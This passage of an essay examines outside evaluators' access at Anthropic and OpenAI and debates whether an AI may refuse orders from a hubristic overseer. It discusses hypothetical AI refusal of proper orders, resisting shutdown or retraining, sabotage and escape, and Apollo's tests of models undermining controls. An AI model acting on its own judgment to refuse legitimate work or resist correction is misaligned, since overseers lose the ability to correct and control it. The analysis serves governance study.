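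METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

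In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a serious weakness if the chief executive's personality has changed. Still, if a company suddenly expelled its evaluators, outsiders would have a fairly clear warning.

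OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. In September, OpenAI had said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

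Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that this falls well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist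 yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits may be tolerable for testing models, but they would badly hamper anyone trying to tell whether a leader had changed. Staff are usually the first to see that a leader has stopped listening, and their messages would show when it began. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That is a sensible precaution against gossip, but a hubristic chief executive could stop the company from confirming anything embarrassing. Apollo could then reveal only that OpenAI had declined.

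One of Transluce's terms would be worth copying for overseers. Its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there directly. An overseer's reviewer could likewise give a full account to the people who can remove the overseer and a redacted one to the public. This would protect secrets fairly well, provided those people did not owe their positions to the overseer.

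### Whether the AI may refuse

If every human safeguard fails, the AI itself might still refuse to help. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. The reasoning is close to Hibbard's point that AI could replace soldiers who might refuse. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether they can still be held to account, and how openly they are acting. It should never help with the most flagrant attempts. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also has specialised models that it does not fully fit.

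The constitution distinguishes refusing to help from resisting correction. Claude may decline a task and explain why, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to stop its legitimate overseers from retraining it or shutting it down. Even if it has strong evidence that the people giving it orders have no right to do so, it should stop helping and become passive rather than resist. The final say on safety belongs to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, not to any one person. A chief executive who bypassed those processes would have no special claim on Claude's obedience, but might have one after gaining control of them.

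Supporters of conditional obedience can say that it protects against an overseer who changes only after being chosen. It also works immediately, whereas a board might take months to act. It does not require the AI to be wise about everything, just as a soldier who could not write a constitution can still recognise that he should not fire on a peaceful crowd.

Opponents worry that the AI's judgement could be wrong. It might have learned a distorted idea of legitimacy in training, or a rival might give it forged evidence that its overseer had staged a coup. It could then prevent people from repairing it while appearing to act on principle. This is why Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal. If abuses were rare, many refusals would be mistakes even from a fairly accurate AI. Suppose ten of 1,000 important orders are abusive, and the AI refuses 90% of the abusive orders and 1% of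 the proper ones. It would refuse nine abusive orders and about ten proper ones.

How much those ten mistakes matter depends on what the AI refuses. If it declines to help with a project, the overseer can explain, appeal to the rest of the panel or find another way. If it refuses to shut down, nobody may be able to correct it again. The constitution's distinction between these two kinds of refusal therefore removes much of the danger, but also some of the protection, because a hubristic overseer can retrain an AI that refuses only to help. Opponents can also doubt that training would keep the two separate in an AI convinced its overseer was doing wrong.

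Conditional obedience also has practical drawbacks. In an emergency, an overseer can't be certain that the AI will carry out an order. The AI also needs to know enough about the purpose of its work to judge it, which makes it harder to divide a secret project into harmless-looking parts.

The constitution's test for power would also miss much of what Owen and Davidson describe. The House of Commons voted for the invasion of Iraq, and Parliament passed the poll tax. An AI that refused only to help with illegitimate seizures of power would probably have helped Blair with the invasion and Thatcher with the tax. To stop a reckless but lawful order, it would need permission to refuse because it thought its overseer was being foolish, and its overseers would then be obeying its judgement about policy.
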